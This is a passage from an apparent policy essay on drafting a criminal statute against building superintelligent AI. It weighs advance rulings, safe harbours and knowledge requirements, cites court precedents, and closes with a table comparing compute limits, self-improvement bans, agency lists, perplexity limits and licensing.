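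A ruling could settle questions of interpretation, such as whether "automate" covers agents that only run experiments chosen by people, but not what an untrained model will be able to do. The doctoral student whose agents ran experiments overnight could get an answer within a month instead of relying on a university lawyer's guess. The Justice Department would have to issue these rulings until the new department had staff, and both departments would have to follow them. Courts already offer some protection to people who rely on official advice. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a company charged with polluting a river should have been allowed to show that the government's regulations had misled it.

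The last option is to require knowledge where the bill reportedly requires only recklessness. The chief executive who approved a training run after reading of a one-in-four chance of a banned trait would then probably not be guilty of developing the model, but keeping it after tests had revealed the trait would still be a crime. This change would largely remove the risk of prison for guessing wrong, but it would also give companies a reason to avoid finding out whether a model had a banned trait. Courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge only in narrow circumstances. Under *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a person must believe there is a high probability that something is true and deliberately avoid confirming it, and one in four is hardly a high probability. Congress would therefore have to combine a knowledge requirement with a duty to test.

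A safe harbour and a knowledge requirement would work well together, because the duty to test would produce unwelcome results and the safe harbour would protect companies that reported them. Even with both, a jury would not know which humans a system has to exceed to count as a superintelligence. An advance ruling could answer that for one company, but Congress would do better to answer it in the statute.

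### The approaches compared

The ratings below are judgements about a reasonably well-drafted version of each approach.

| Approach | Can a developer know beforehand? | Does it catch the dangerous case? | How easily can a company evade it? | How fast does it go out of date? | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limit | Yes, by calculation | Large models only | Fairly easily, through small or reused models | Fast, unless officials keep lowering it | Better algorithms make forbidden abilities possible below the limit |
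| Ban on unsupervised self-improvement | Mostly, because the developer chooses the procedure | The most likely route to superintelligence, but not one that people approve | Easily, through careless approval | Slowly, until a new method avoids the wording | Honest human approval may not make the result safe |
| Agency list | Yes for listed models, no for new ones | Only after someone has built it | Very easily if it names models, less so if it uses test scores | Fast, without constant additions | Building the first dangerous model is legal |
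| Perplexity limit | Yes, by forecasting and by watching the training run | Misses abilities that come from later training | Fairly easily, without skilled auditors | Slowly for pretraining, fast for later training | It can ban a weaker model and allow a stronger one |
| Licence, with prison for evasion or lying | Yes, if the trigger is clear | Depends on the regulator's skill | Mainly by staying below the trigger or deceiving the regulator | Slowly, if the regulator can update its rules | The regulator may approve something it does not understand |
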